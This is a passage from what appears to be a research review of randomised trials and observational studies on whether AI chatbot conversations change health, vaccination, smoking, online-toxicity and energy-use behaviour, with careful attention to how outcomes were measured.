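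In other cases researchers can't find a person's record at all, and they may wrongly conclude that the person did nothing. Suppose that 20% of a control group and 26% of a chatbot group actually see a doctor. If the matching misses a tenth of each group, and the researchers assume that these people didn't see a doctor, they will find 18% and 23.4%. The difference shrinks from 6 percentage points to 5.4, and a trial would need about 880 people per group instead of 770 to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Tahamont, Jelveh and colleagues warn that criminal justice trials lose statistical power when researchers match datasets that share no identifier.

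As with self-reports, unequal errors do more harm than equal ones. If the matching misses 5% of the chatbot group and 15% of the control group, the difference grows to 7.7 points, and a 2-point difference would appear even if the chatbot had no effect. Readers can rarely check for this. In *Reporting transparency and completeness in trials*, 55 of 60 trials that used electronic records got the lowest rating for how well they reported their linkage, and none got the highest.

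Even perfect matching can't find actions that the records don't cover. J-PAL gives an invented example of a home-care programme that also helps people enrol in Medicaid, the US public insurance for people on low incomes. The programme cuts hospital admissions from 800 to 700. But because more of its clients now have Medicaid, the admissions recorded in Medicaid's files rise from 400 to 500, so the programme appears to increase admissions. A chatbot that tells people how to register with a clinic could create the same false impression in the clinic's files.

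The codes in these records can also be misleading. *CONSORT extension for the reporting of randomised controlled trials conducted using cohorts* (Kwakkenbos, Imran and colleagues, 2021), a reporting standard for trials that use existing records, asks researchers to report any changes in coding. If a hospital starts to count phone calls as visits halfway through a study, recorded visits will jump even if nobody acts differently. Random assignment helps with this because the new code applies to both groups, but it doesn't help when the treatment changes how often doctors look for a condition. In the Chinese trial, patients with the chatbot had more tests, so their files may later contain more diagnoses even if they were no sicker than the others.

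Despite these problems, records are still worth using because they can show effects that surveys miss. J-PAL describes an experiment in Oregon that gave poor adults health insurance. In a survey, the researchers found no significant change in visits to emergency rooms, but in the hospitals' records they found a 40% increase. The difference arose partly because the records were more accurate than people's answers.

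### What changed at the hospital

The table shows the main results for the 11,666 completed visits to the 117 doctors. The 95% intervals are calculated from the published standard errors. The average covers both groups, so the 87% for prescriptions is slightly below the control group's 88.8%.

| Outcome of the visit | Average | Effect of offering the chatbot, in points | Estimated effect among users, in points |
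|---|---|---|---|
| Any medicine prescribed | 87% | −4.6 (−5.8 to −3.4) | −27 (−34 to −19) |
| Traditional Chinese medicine prescribed | 18% | −2.2 (−3.6 to −0.8) | −13 (−21 to −5) |
| Antibiotics prescribed | 13% | −1.5 (−2.7 to −0.3) | −9 (−16 to −2) |
| Any diagnostic test | 23% | +2.7 (1.1 to 4.3) | +16 (7 to 25) |
| Return to the hospital within two weeks | 16% | −1.2 (−2.6 to 0.2) | −7 (−15 to 1) |

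For every 22 visits where the chatbot was offered, one fewer ended in a prescription. The effects on prescriptions and tests were too large to be explained by chance, and they remained when the researchers counted only each patient's first visit. Total spending per visit did not clearly change, because the savings on medicine were about equal to the extra cost of tests.

The fall in return visits is much weaker evidence. It could be due to chance. Even if it is real, patients who didn't come back may have recovered, or they may have gone to a different hospital, which these files wouldn't show. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the fall reflects better health.

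Doctors prescribe drugs and order tests, so the AI conversation affected these outcomes through a second conversation, with a doctor who could have refused. The trial is strong evidence that a conversation with an AI can change what happens to a person the next day, but weaker evidence about what patients do when the decision is theirs alone.

### From the offer to the people who used it

The 4.6-point effect is the right figure for a hospital deciding whether to send out the link. It understates the chatbot's effect on people who used it, because it averages them with the 83% who did not. If the offer made no difference to people who ignored it, the whole effect comes from the 17.1% who used the chatbot, and the average effect on them is 4.6 ÷ 0.171, or about 27 points. Economists call this the *local average treatment effect*. The margin of error grows by about the same factor, so the larger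 figure is no more certain than the smaller one.

EGAP's *10 Things You Need to Know About the Local Average Treatment Effect*, a guide for researchers, explains that the division is valid only if the offer has no effect except through use (the *exclusion restriction*). That is easy to doubt here, because the hospital sent a separate message encouraging patients to use the tool, and according to the registration, these patients would be prompted to learn about their health conditions and prepare for the visit. Patients could have done that with a search engine or by asking a relative who is a nurse. If the message alone had lowered prescriptions by 1 point among people who never opened the chatbot, those people would account for 0.83 of the 4.6 points, and the effect among users would fall from 27 to 22.

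The size of the estimate is another reason for caution. If users would otherwise have received prescriptions as often as the control group, a fall of 27 percentage points means that only about 62% did. Yet four out of five conversations were just one message from the patient and one reply. A single reply may matter a lot when the visit lasts nine minutes, but part of the effect may well have come from the invitation rather than the conversation.

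The estimate applies only to people who used this chatbot because this hospital offered it, and a different invitation would attract different users. Older patients seldom opened the link, and they might respond more or less strongly to the same advice.

### What the chatbot had told patients

From the records alone, the researchers would have known that prescriptions fell but not why. The conversation logs suggest that the chatbot's advice was the reason. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4o to classify the chatbot's replies by whether they recommended a treatment or test and whether they urged caution.

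Most patients had only described their symptoms and asked for the cause. Just 11% of their messages mentioned ordinary medicines and 9% mentioned tests, but the chatbot brought up each subject in nearly 60% of its replies. When it discussed tests, it recommended them without any caution 94.5% of the time, compared with 19% for ordinary medicines, 8% for antibiotics and 4% for traditional Chinese medicine. Patients therefore arrived after being encouraged to get tested and warned about drugs, and their records showed more testing and less medication.

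Chen and colleagues think this advice is lopsided because developers want to avoid legal trouble, since a harmful drug recommendation could bring a lawsuit while an unnecessary test costs the developer nothing. They sent the same opening messages to six other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. All six recommended tests without caution at least 92% of the time, but they recommended medicines without caution only 10% to 56% of the time. A different chatbot might therefore have increased testing about as much and reduced prescribing less.

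The doctors' attitudes also fit the explanation that patients repeated the chatbot's advice and some doctors listened. Among doctors who said in a later survey that knowledge patients pick up elsewhere is "very helpful", the offer lowered prescribing by about 10 points and raised testing by about 9. Among the rest, prescribing fell by 3.5 points and testing barely changed. Some doctors may also have ordered tests to protect themselves against better-informed patients, but then testing should not have risen mainly among those who welcomed patients' knowledge.

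However, the advice in the logs can't easily explain the whole fall in prescriptions for traditional Chinese medicine. The subject came up in only 11% of replies, and so in at most about 14% of conversations, but the estimated fall among users was 13 points. To cause that fall alone, the advice would have had to prevent a prescription almost every time a patient read it. More probably, the chatbot's warnings about other drugs made patients wary of medicine in general, or the true effect is near 5 points, the lower end of its interval. The researchers also didn't randomize the advice, so the match between advice and outcome is good circumstantial evidence but doesn't test whether the advice caused the outcome.

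### Other patients and later visits

Doctors who repeatedly hear the same warnings about antibiotics from patients might prescribe fewer to everyone. The control group would then get fewer prescriptions too, and the trial would understate the chatbot's effect. To check for this, Chen and colleagues compared control patients, who had no chatbot access but whose doctors also saw chatbot users, with patients of the 62 doctors whose patients never had the chatbot. They found no significant difference in any outcome. The two groups of doctors also practised alike after the trial ended.

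This result shows only that the doctors' habits didn't change when fewer than 9% of the visits in the main analysis followed a chat. Doctors might adapt if half of their patients arrived with an AI's opinion.

The researchers used the same patient identifiers to find visits from October to December 2025, three to six months after the trial. About 46% of the 8,166 patients came back at least once, with no clear difference between the groups. Doctors now prescribed medicine equally often to both. Visits by patients who had been offered the chatbot were still 1.6 percentage points more likely to include a test, though this could be chance, since the interval runs from about −0.2 to 3.4. If the effect is real, patients may have learned to ask for tests, or they may have kept consulting other AI tools. This follow-up didn't depend on patients answering a survey or remembering the trial.

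### What patients said and what the files show

Patients in the trial also answered a survey on the day of the visit or the day after, and the survey results differ from those in the records. Of the patients offered the chatbot, 84.5% said they intended to follow the doctor's advice fully, compared with 90% of the control group. After adjustment for patient characteristics and for which doctor they saw, the gap was 4.1 percentage points, with an interval from about 0.4 to 7.8.

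In the hospital's files, by contrast, Chen and colleagues found no meaningful difference in whether patients attended their appointments, bought their prescribed medicines or completed the tests the doctor ordered. Only the last two measure whether patients followed the doctor's advice, because patients had not yet heard it when they decided whether to attend.

The paper's introduction nevertheless mentions a reduction in "observed" compliance, which refers to the doctors' opinions. Nothing in the trial's records shows that patients complied less. After the trial, 171 of the 179 doctors answered a survey, and those who had met chatbot users were 5.7 points less likely to describe their patients as very compliant. With so few doctors, a gap of that size could easily be chance. A further analysis of whether doctors with more chatbot users reported less compliance was only marginally significant.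 The doctors were also judging all their patients, of whom only a small minority had used the chatbot.

One explanation for the contrast is that the survey reached an unusual group. Only 11% of patients with access to the chatbot answered it, compared with 13.5% of the control group, and those who did may have had stronger views about their doctor. Another is that people often don't do what they say they intend to do. The records cover about 5,000 visits with a prescription in each group. If patients bought the medicine 90% of the time, the trial had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 1.7 percentage points, so it would very probably have detected a fall in purchases as large as the fall in stated intentions.

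The comparison of purchases, however, presumably covers only patients who received a prescription, and the chatbot reduced their number. Patients reluctant to take medicine may have talked the doctor out of prescribing it, which would leave the more willing ones to be counted. Purchases also don't show whether patients took the medicine. A patient who told the survey that she would not follow the advice completely may have bought the tablets and stopped taking them after three days, and the hospital's files would look the same as if she had finished the packet.

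## Do AI conversations lead people to get vaccinated, seek treatment or stop smoking?

In a trial in Chinese schools, 7.1% of parents who could use a vaccine chatbot for two weeks booked or obtained an HPV vaccination for their daughters, compared with 1.8% of parents in the control group. Most of these parents had only booked, and 1.3% of daughters in the chatbot group had received a dose, compared with 0.1% in the control group. Unlike the patients in the hospital trial, who already had appointments when they saw a chatbot, these parents had to arrange the vaccination themselves.

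### Bookings and doses

Hou and colleagues ran the trial in early 2024 in ten middle schools in Shanghai and Anhui province, where families pay for the vaccine. They randomised 180 whole classes instead of individual parents (a *cluster randomised trial*), which made it less likely that a control parent would get the chatbot link from a classmate's family. Parents in half of the classes got a chatbot built on GPT-4. It used a database covering safety, prices and how to make an appointment, which public health experts had checked. Coordinators sent these parents the link again every four days. The other parents got only the usual local vaccination campaigns.

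The researchers checked doses against official vaccination records, but they relied on parents' reports for bookings because the area has no single appointment system. Bookings account for 4.1 of the 5.3 percentage points between the groups, so about three-quarters of the effect depends on self-reports. That part of the effect would disappear if four extra parents in every hundred in the chatbot group falsely reported a booking, perhaps because the reminders made them feel they ought to have one.

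The doses are firmer evidence, but there were only 17 in the chatbot group and one in the control group, a difference of about one dose for every 80 parents. Parents in the same class tend to behave alike, which makes the estimate less precise. If they were as alike on doses as on the main outcome, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about 0.2 to 2.3 percentage points. The chatbot group probably got more doses, but how many more is uncertain.

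Two weeks was also too short for most of the booked vaccinations to take place. Many parents wanted the vaccine that covers nine types of the virus, and that vaccine was so scarce that the wait was often six months or more. A second search of the vaccination records would show how many of the 75 parents who had booked went ahead later and how many dropped out.

The largest difference in the trial was in the share of parents who said they had consulted a health professional about the vaccine, which was 49.1% with the chatbot and 17.6% without. Nobody checked these answers. The chatbot could also reply in the role of an "expert" or a "nurse", and some parents may have counted a chat with the "nurse" as a consultation. But only a lot of confusion or exaggeration could produce a gap of more than 30 points, so the chatbot group probably did consult professionals more often.

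### Missing parents and parents with no recorded chat

The paper wrongly calls its main analysis intention-to-treat, since the analysis leaves out 633 of the 3,304 randomised parents, mostly because they didn't answer the follow-up survey or because the person who answered didn't match the one who had enrolled. The losses were almost equal, at 19.3% of the chatbot group and 19.0% of the control group. If none of the missing parents had booked or vaccinated, the rates would be 5.7% in the chatbot group and 1.5% in the control group. Even if none of the missing chatbot parents had booked or vaccinated, more than a fifth of the missing control parents would have had to do so to erase the difference. Attrition is therefore a poor explanation for the result.

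A more serious doubt is that, within the chatbot group, parents with no recorded chat booked or vaccinated at least as often as parents with one. The researchers matched 1,051 of the group's 1,294 parents to a real conversation in the chatbot's logs, and 69 of these parents (6.6%) booked or vaccinated. The group's total was 92, so the other 23 must have been among the 243 parents with no matched conversation (9.5%).

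Hou and colleagues say the matching may have missed some users who entered the wrong details or whose relatives used the chatbot for them. If that was true of most of the 243, chatbot use could explain the figures. But if many of them never opened the chatbot, something else must have prompted them, most likely the reminder sent every four days. The typical user logged in once, and sessions typically lasted about three minutes. Control parents got no reminders, so the trial measures the combined effect of the reminders and the conversation. Researchers could separate the two by sending a third group the same reminders with a link to a leaflet instead of the chatbot.

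Among confirmed users, those who used the chatbot most were about twice as likely as the rest to act. This is weak evidence that longer use helps, because parents who are close to booking have more to ask.

### How parents can act without becoming more willing

The chatbot did not detectably change how many parents were willing to vaccinate their daughters. Willingness fell slightly in both groups, from 74.3% to 70.9% with the chatbot and from 72.1% to 68.1% without it.

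The chatbot group's extra bookings most likely came from parents who were already willing to have their daughters vaccinated. The group had 961 such parents at the start. Even if all 92 parents who acted were among them, nine in ten willing parents had still done nothing after two weeks. Researchers who study intentions call such people "inclined abstainers". Some of them may only have needed to know whether their daughter was the right age, what each vaccine cost and where to book. Parents' questions to the chatbot were most often about safety (24%), followed by age and eligibility (13%). The chatbot group gained 0.7 points more than the control group on a ten-point test of HPV knowledge. The researchers could check whether the extra bookings came from willing parents by looking at how the 92 parents had answered the willingness question at the start.

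Persuasion may still have contributed. Hou and colleagues counted both "willing" and "strongly willing" as willing, so their result does not capture parents who moved from one to the other. The interval also includes a relative increase of up to 7%, or about 5 percentage points, which is as large as the effect on bookings and doses together.

In the first version of the protocol, willingness was one of two main outcomes, because the researchers didn't know whether they would get access to vaccination records. They made it a secondary outcome before formal recruitment began. A trial that measured only willingness would have found no effect from the chatbot. In the 45-day trial with reluctant parents, by contrast, intentions rose but reported vaccinations did not detectably increase.

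A much larger trial also suggests that chatbots can work by making vaccination easier. *Effects of a smartphone-based chatbot intervention on influenza and COVID-19 vaccine uptake* (Wong, Chan and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment with 249,705 people in Argentina, in which a WhatsApp chatbot more than tripled the number of people who got a COVID-19 vaccine. The chatbot simplified getting vaccinated and did not try to overcome people's doubts.

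### Two flu-vaccine studies in Hong Kong

A small study of older people most closely resembles the HPV trial because it also used a language model with a checked database. In *Effectiveness, Usability, and Acceptability of ChatGPT With Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), Wang, Tsang and colleagues gave 45 people aged 65 or over a month's access to a chatbot built on GPT-4o. None had received that season's flu vaccine, which is free for their age group in public hospitals. Three months after the start, 15 of the 45 (33%) had received it, compared with 8 of 55 (15%) in a comparison group, and everyone who reported a vaccination could show a receipt.

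The researchers lacked the money for a randomised trial, so they took the comparison group from a separate survey of health habits. People who agree to try a vaccination chatbot may be more open to the vaccine than people who agree to a general survey. After a month, interviewers also phoned the chatbot group, but not the comparison group, to ask whether they intended to get the vaccine. Nine of the 15 vaccinations came after that call, so the question–behaviour effect could explain part of the difference between the groups. The result would no longer be statistically significant with one fewer vaccination in the chatbot group.

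Wong and colleagues did randomise, and they found a far larger effect. They recruited 612 adults of Indian, Pakistani and Nepali origin through six community centres, then assigned three centres to a chatbot and three to a waiting list. The chatbot followed a script in English, Urdu or Nepali and did not use a language model. It sent messages and reminders twice a week for four weeks, explained how to book and could pass questions to a human assistant. Three months later, vaccination records showed that 68.0% of the chatbot group had received a flu vaccine, compared with 2.0% of the control group.

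It is hard to believe that a scripted app had such a large effect. The researchers had planned the trial assuming vaccination rates of 30% with the chatbot and 15% without it. The trial's weakness is that it had only six centres. There are only 20 ways to assign three of them to the chatbot, so even if it had no effect, the three centres with the highest vaccination rates would all be in the chatbot group one time in 20. An outing to a clinic or an enthusiastic member of staff at those centres could have raised vaccination regardless of the app.

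The paper is also unclear about when the control centres got the chatbot. According to the paper, they got it as soon as the other centres had finished with it, which could mean before the three-month check or after the last survey. If they got it before the check, it had almost no effect on the control group, where the number of people with a flu vaccine went from four to six.

The same app did not detectably increase COVID-19 vaccinations. In the chatbot group, 2.3% of people got the vaccine, compared with 0.7% in the control group. Intentions to get it did rise at first. Wong and colleagues note that the pandemic had eased and that official advice recommended another dose only for priority groups. Many participants who said they were likely to get the vaccine may have had no particular reason to do so that month.

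### From advice to a first appointment

Chatbots often tell people in distress to contact a professional or a helpline, but researchers know little about whether people follow this advice. Most studies look only at what the chatbot writes. In Sentio's *An AI Chatbot Withdrew as Users Disclosed More Suicide Risk*, for example, the model named a specific source of help, such as a crisis line, in 41% of its responses. Measuring whether users then call would require matching chats to a helpline's call records, and no published study seems to do this. Many helplines let callers stay anonymous, so their records have no identifier to match. A company could count how often users tap the helpline's number, but some users will hang up before anyone answers.

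Earlier research gives little reason to assume that people follow such advice. Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, cite findings that few people call a helpline when a search engine refers them to one, although helplines reduce the immediate risk for those who call. They also collected written accounts from 53 people who had turned to an AI in a mental health crisis. Many did so because they could not get professional help or were afraid of burdening someone, and a phone number does not remove either obstacle.

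The best data on referrals come from England, where people can refer themselves to the NHS's talking therapies for anxiety and depression. Some services put a chatbot called Limbic Access on their websites. *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency* describes how the chatbot asks for the person's details and symptoms and attaches the answers to the referral record, so the outcome is in the service's own files. In 2024, Habicht, Viswanathan and colleagues compared 14 services that had adopted the chatbot with 14 that used an ordinary online form, using data on 129,400 patients. Referrals rose by 15% in the first group and 6% in the second. The increase was larger among ethnic minorities (29%).

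The study did not randomly assign services to use the chatbot. According to The Mental Elf, a website that reviews mental health research, the researchers carefully matched services on factors such as waiting times and earlier referral numbers. But a service that buys a new tool may also be advertising more or reorganising in other ways. Most of the researchers worked for Limbic, which sells the chatbot. Visitors to a therapy service's website are already looking for help, so the study can test whether a chatbot helps them complete a referral, but not whether a conversation with a general chatbot would lead someone to visit the website.

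Many referrals also don't lead to treatment. *Short-Form Psychoeducation Videos* reports that of 1.8 million people referred to these services in 2023, 1.2 million attended a first session, which is an assessment, and fewer than 700,000 attended a second. Suppose a service used to get 1,000 referrals and the chatbot brings in 90 more than a form would have. At the national rates, about 60 of those 90 would attend the assessment and at most 35 would return to start therapy. The real numbers could be higher or lower, since people who needed a chatbot to finish the form may differ from other patients.

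One randomised trial measured whether people started treatment. In *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists*, 60 people waiting for eating disorder treatment either used a scripted chatbot once or did not. A month later, 15 of the 30 in the chatbot group said they had started treatment, compared with 14 of the 30 in the control group. With so few people, the trial could have missed even a large effect. The chatbot also had little chance to affect this outcome, because the clinic decides when someone reaches the top of its waitlist.

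### Checking whether people have stopped smoking

Researchers can check a person's claim to have quit smoking by testing their breath, saliva or urine, which is called *biochemical verification*. A breath test for carbon monoxide shows whether someone has smoked in roughly the past day. Saliva and urine can be tested for cotinine, which the body makes from nicotine and which remains for several days. These tests cover only the recent past, so a person who smokes at weekends could pass a breath test on a Thursday. People who no longer smoke can also test positive for cotinine if they use nicotine patches or vapes.

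Measured quit rates are considerably lower when researchers verify what people report. In *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation in Low-Income Adults*, a 2025 trial of two smartphone apps, 129 people said they had not smoked in the past week, but tests confirmed this for only 60 of them.

The other 69 weren't necessarily lying, because people who never provide a sample usually count as smokers. *Automated Tobacco Cessation Intervention for Parents in Pediatric Primary Care* reports a trial in which 158 parents said they had quit, but only 71 returned a sample. The test confirmed 60 of the 71, or 85%. Because the other 87 sent nothing, the confirmed quit rate is probably too low and the claimed rate too high.

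The choice between the two measures can also change a trial's conclusion. *Instant messaging-delivered brief motivational interviewing for noncommunicable disease patients* describes a trial of 728 smokers who had a chronic illness and did not intend to quit. After a year, 36 people in the counselling group and 27 in the control group said they had not smoked for a week, a difference that could be due to chance. Tests confirmed abstinence in 15 and 5 people respectively, a statistically significant difference. The gap between the groups was almost the same on both measures, at nine and ten people, but it was easier to detect with testing because the control group had fewer verified quitters than self-reported ones. However, people who had got to know a counsellor may have been more willing to take the test.

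Missing answers can cause even bigger problems when there is no test. *Does the addition of a supportive chatbot promote user engagement* (2019) compared a quit-smoking app with and without a scripted chatbot among 57,214 users. Only 6,111 answered the survey a month later. If everyone who didn't answer is counted as a smoker, 15.8% quit with the chatbot and 7.1% without. Among those who answered, the figures are 79.5% and 73.3%. The published percentages imply that about 20% of the chatbot group answered the survey, compared with about 10% of the control group, so most of the apparent doubling in quitting came from the difference in response rates.

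### Quit-smoking chatbots built on language models

The published studies of language-model chatbots for smokers are too small or too short to show whether people quit. Abroms, Wysota and colleagues (2025), in *ChatGPT-Based Chatbot for Help Quitting Smoking via Text Messaging*, gave 23 smokers a ChatGPT-based adviser for four weeks to see whether they would use and like it. Liu, Calle and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Enabled Personalized Smoking Cessation Intervention With the Aipaca Chatbot*, also tested feasibility. They measured how prepared smokers felt to quit before and after a counselling session, which is an in-chat reaction and doesn't show whether they quit.

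A randomised trial under way at the University of Hong Kong mainly tests whether a language-model chatbot leads to a higher verified quit rate than the control condition, according to Tundra Space's *Real-time Smoking Cessation Instant Messaging Support*, an entry in a directory of clinical trials. Participants in the chatbot group get 12 weeks of support on WhatsApp, brief advice and a referral to quitting services. The trial has finished recruiting, but its results are not yet available. The university has also registered a follow-up trial, with 998 participants planned, of a chatbot designed to keep smokers more engaged.

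Until then, the strongest recent result comes from a trial that combined a chatbot with a person. Luk, Su and colleagues (2026) recruited 590 people at two Hong Kong clinics who had stopped smoking between 3 and 30 days earlier. According to NAQC, an association of North American quit-smoking helplines, one group got three months of messages from a live counsellor and access to a supportive chatbot, while the control group got generic advice by text. Six months later, 46% of the first group and 36% of the second had stayed off cigarettes, according to Pharmacy Daily (2026), and the researchers describe the abstinence as validated. This is a useful effect, about one extra non-smoker for every ten people. But everyone with the chatbot also had the counsellor, so we can't tell how much the chatbot contributed, if anything. Testing that would have required a third group with only the chatbot.

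### The main results side by side

In the last column of the table, the group with the chatbot comes first.

| Study | Comparison | Outcome | Who recorded it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hou, HPV vaccine | Language-model chatbot and reminders against usual campaigns; classes randomised | Dose within two weeks | Official vaccination records | 1.3% v 0.1% |
| Same trial | Same | Booking without a dose yet | Parents | 5.8% v 1.7% |
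| Same trial | Same | Consulted a health professional | Parents | 49.1% v 17.6% |
| Wang and colleagues, flu vaccine | Language-model chatbot against a separate survey group; not randomised | Vaccination within three months | Participants, with receipts | 33% v 15% |
| Wong and colleagues, flu vaccine | Scripted chatbot against waiting list; six centres randomised | Vaccination by three months after the programme | Vaccination records | 68.0% v 2.0% |
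| Habicht and colleagues, talking therapies | Chatbot against online form; services matched, not randomised | Growth in referrals | The services' referral records | 15% v 6% |
| *The Effectiveness of a Chatbot Single-Session Intervention for People on Waitlists* | Scripted chatbot against no chatbot; people randomised | Started treatment within a month | Participants | 50% v 47% |
| Luk and colleagues, smoking | Counsellor and chatbot against generic texts; people randomised | Not smoking at six months | Researchers, with validation | 46% v 36% |

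## Do people who promise change in a chat behave differently afterwards?

Researchers invited Reddit users who had just posted an abusive comment to talk with a chatbot about how they behave online. In the second half of the trial, a third of those who replied reflected on their own conduct, and some said they would do better. Reddit's records for the next month showed no difference in behavior between the people who got a chatbot and a control group who had agreed to chat but never got one.

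In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) had both the transcripts and the logs, so they could compare what people said with what they did. A user who tells a chatbot that he will be kinder is stating an intention in his own words instead of ticking a box on a survey.

### Talking about a removed comment

Moderators of seven Reddit communities, each with between 464,000 and 37 million members, gave the researchers access to their logs. Between August 2023 and April 2024, the researchers contacted users whose comments had just been removed and were also rated as probably toxic by Perspective, a model that scores text for toxicity. Of 7,393 people invited, 893 (12%) agreed to take part. Nobody was paid, so this trial avoids the doubt about whether people would talk to a persuasive chatbot outside a paid survey.

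After people had agreed, the researchers randomly assigned 553 of them to a chatbot and 340 to the control group.

In the first wave, the chatbot quoted the removed comment and asked the user why they wrote it. Depending on the version, it then explained what was wrong with the comment, told stories about the harm such comments do, or appealed to the community's norms. Many users found it condescending. For the second wave, the researchers made the chatbot more casual and told it not to dwell on particular comments. It opened by asking either what makes an online conversation productive or whether the user had ever behaved online in a way they weren't proud of.

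About 457 of the 553 people answered the opening question, and a typical conversation had three messages from each side. Among those who answered, the share who showed some reflection rose from 12% in the first wave to 34% in the second, while the share who were hostile fell from 29% to 11%. The gentler chatbot may not explain all of this change, because the invitation was also different. About 20% of people accepted the first invitation, which mentioned the removed comment, but only 9% accepted the vaguer second one, and those 9% may already have been more reflective.

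The 34% also combines users who said they would behave better with users who only examined their behaviour, so the share who promised to change is smaller. Some of the self-aware users had no regrets, including one who enjoyed being able to "vent out vitriol" without consequences. Another user called the conversation cathartic and promised to spread less toxicity.

### What the logs recorded

The researchers compared each person's comments in the four weeks before and after the removal. They also checked whether moderators removed another of their comments and, in the second wave, whether Reddit suspended the account. The table compares everyone assigned to a chatbot with the control group, with 95% intervals in brackets. The values of *d* are converted from the published coefficients.

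| Outcome | First wave (305 v 91 people) | Second wave (248 v 249 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Another comment removed | −2.4 points (−13.2 to 8.4) | +0.2 points (−8.0 to 8.5) |
| Account suspended | Not measured | −0.8 points (−6.3 to 4.6) |
| Average toxicity of comments | *d* = −0.09 (−0.32 to 0.15) | *d* = 0.05 (−0.13 to 0.22) |
| Share of comments that were toxic | *d* = −0.04 (−0.28 to 0.19) | *d* = 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.20) |
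| Comments anywhere on Reddit | *d* = 0.04 (−0.20 to 0.27) | *d* = 0.05 (−0.10 to 0.19) |
| Comments in the same community | *d* = 0.08 (−0.15 to 0.32) | *d* = −0.05 (−0.22 to 0.12) |

All the intervals include zero. With the two waves combined, the chatbots are unlikely to have cut repeat removals by more than about 7 percentage points or average toxicity by more than a *d* of 0.14. A large general improvement is therefore very unlikely, but repeat removals could still have fallen by 5 points, which moderators might welcome from a tool that requires little of them. Since only 12% of people accepted the invitation, a fall of that size would mean one fewer repeat offender for every 170 or so people invited.

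These averages include everyone assigned to a chatbot, so a change among only the people who reflected might not show up in them. In the second wave, about 63 of the 248 people in the chatbot group reflected. The interval just allows a fall of 8 points in the whole group. If the chatbot had affected only the people who reflected, that would mean a fall of about 31 points among them. Roughly six in ten people in that wave's control group had another comment removed, so the rate among those who reflected could in theory have halved.

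A second comparison makes it unlikely that reflecting cut users' rate of further removals by 31 points. In the second wave, reflective users were only 2 points less likely than the other people who chatted to have another comment removed (with an interval from 19 points less likely to 16 more). In the first wave they were 13 points more likely, though this could be chance. A 31-point cut would mean they had been far worse offenders than the others beforehand. People chose whether to reflect rather than being randomly assigned, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the comparison gives no sign that reflective users behaved better afterwards.

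### Why good conversations may have changed nothing

Foote and colleagues suggest that some people may have expressed regret to look good to the researchers or the chatbot. The invitation came through the channel that moderators use to write to users, so some may also have hoped to impress the moderators, who could ban them. But plenty of users swore at the chatbot, defended their comments or tried to trick it into misbehaving.

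The researchers also suggest that people meant what they said but failed to follow through. Many users already knew that their comments were toxic, so they learned nothing new when this was pointed out. Several explained that they were rude when others were rude first. Someone who resolves to be civil while calm has to remember this a week later in the middle of an argument, and intentions affect habits less than they affect other behaviour. The chatbots did not ask users for a commitment or an if-then plan, and they did not follow up.

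The trial can't distinguish users who were insincere from those who meant to change but slipped back, because both groups look the same in the logs. A short survey a week later, asking whether people had tried to post differently, would have helped.

There is only weak evidence for the explanation the researchers find most compelling, which is that the people who had good conversations rarely posted toxic comments anyway and so had little to improve. People whose earlier comments were more toxic were more likely to be hostile to the chatbot, but they were not reliably less likely to be reflective (p = 0.12). The group as a whole also had room to improve, since 60% to 70% of the control group had another comment removed within a month. Some of those removals may have been for breaking other rules, such as posting off topic, but the reflective users had about as many comments removed as everyone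 else.

The measures could also have missed improvements in behavior. For example, they would not count an apology to the person insulted. Perspective's scores seem to rise with swearing as well as malice. One removed comment that scored 0.91 out of 1 reads like a joke about teaching someone a rude phrase. A user who became kinder but kept swearing might therefore look unchanged. Because the researchers averaged over four weeks, they could also have missed an improvement that lasted three days.

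Replies can still change what such users post, at least for a short time. In *Generative AI may backfire for counterspeech*, Bär, Maarouf and Feuerriegel (2024) ran an experiment with 2,664 people who had posted hateful messages on X, and followed them for two weeks. A standard public reply warning of the consequences of such posts reduced hate speech. Replies that a language model had tailored to each post did not, and may have made things worse. In *Counterspeech encouraging users to adopt the perspective of minority groups*, Gennaro, Derksen and colleagues (2025) randomised replies to the senders of 2,102 xenophobic messages on Twitter (now X), and found that encouraging people to take the perspective of minorities reduced hate speech. So the Reddit result can't be explained just by users whose behaviour never changes. A public warning also gives people a reason to stop that doesn't depend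 on their good intentions.

The Reddit chatbots ran on GPT-3.5 and early versions of GPT-4, which are far less capable than today's models. A current model might hold a better conversation, most obviously by being better at getting people to reflect. But the older chatbots did get people to reflect, and the problem arose after the conversations ended.

### Weekly advice on saving energy

The trial in Beijing student dormitories, by contrast, did find a change in behaviour. Li and colleagues recruited 233 students at Tsinghua University and recorded their electricity and hot-water use for four weeks. Over the next five weeks, from December 2024 to January 2025, a chatbot sent each student a weekly report on their recent use and how it compared with that of similar students.

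A third of the students, chosen at random, got this report as text, and another third got it as an image. The rest got the image and advice from a language model, which suggested a specific action, described an everyday moment to do it in, and put the likely saving in familiar terms. For instance, a suggestion to take slightly shorter showers came with a description of the student's usual shower routine. The model received the student's profile, latest consumption and comments on earlier suggestions, so the advice changed from week to week.

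| Weekly message | Electricity per room per day | Saving from baseline | Hot water per person per day | Saving from baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text report | 2.58 kWh | 14.1% | 34.7 litres | 4.3% |
| Image report | 2.53 kWh | 16.0% | 32.1 litres | 11.5% |
| Image report with personalised advice | 2.03 kWh | 32.4% | 31.1 litres | 14.1% |

Rooms in the advice group used 0.56 kWh a day less than rooms in the text group (p = 0.014, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1 to 1.0 kWh). They also used 0.49 kWh a day less than rooms in the image group, so the format of the report doesn't explain the saving. The saving reached its full size by the second week and then held steady.

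The advice group used 3.6 litres less hot water a day than the text group, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.087), and only 1 litre less than the image group. The personalised advice may therefore have had little or no effect beyond that of an image of the same figures.

Every group in the trial received reports, so it is unclear whether the text group's 14% saving came from the reports, the weather or the daily recording. Without the text group for comparison, the advice group's whole 32% saving might have been attributed to the language model, whose advice added about 18 percentage points.

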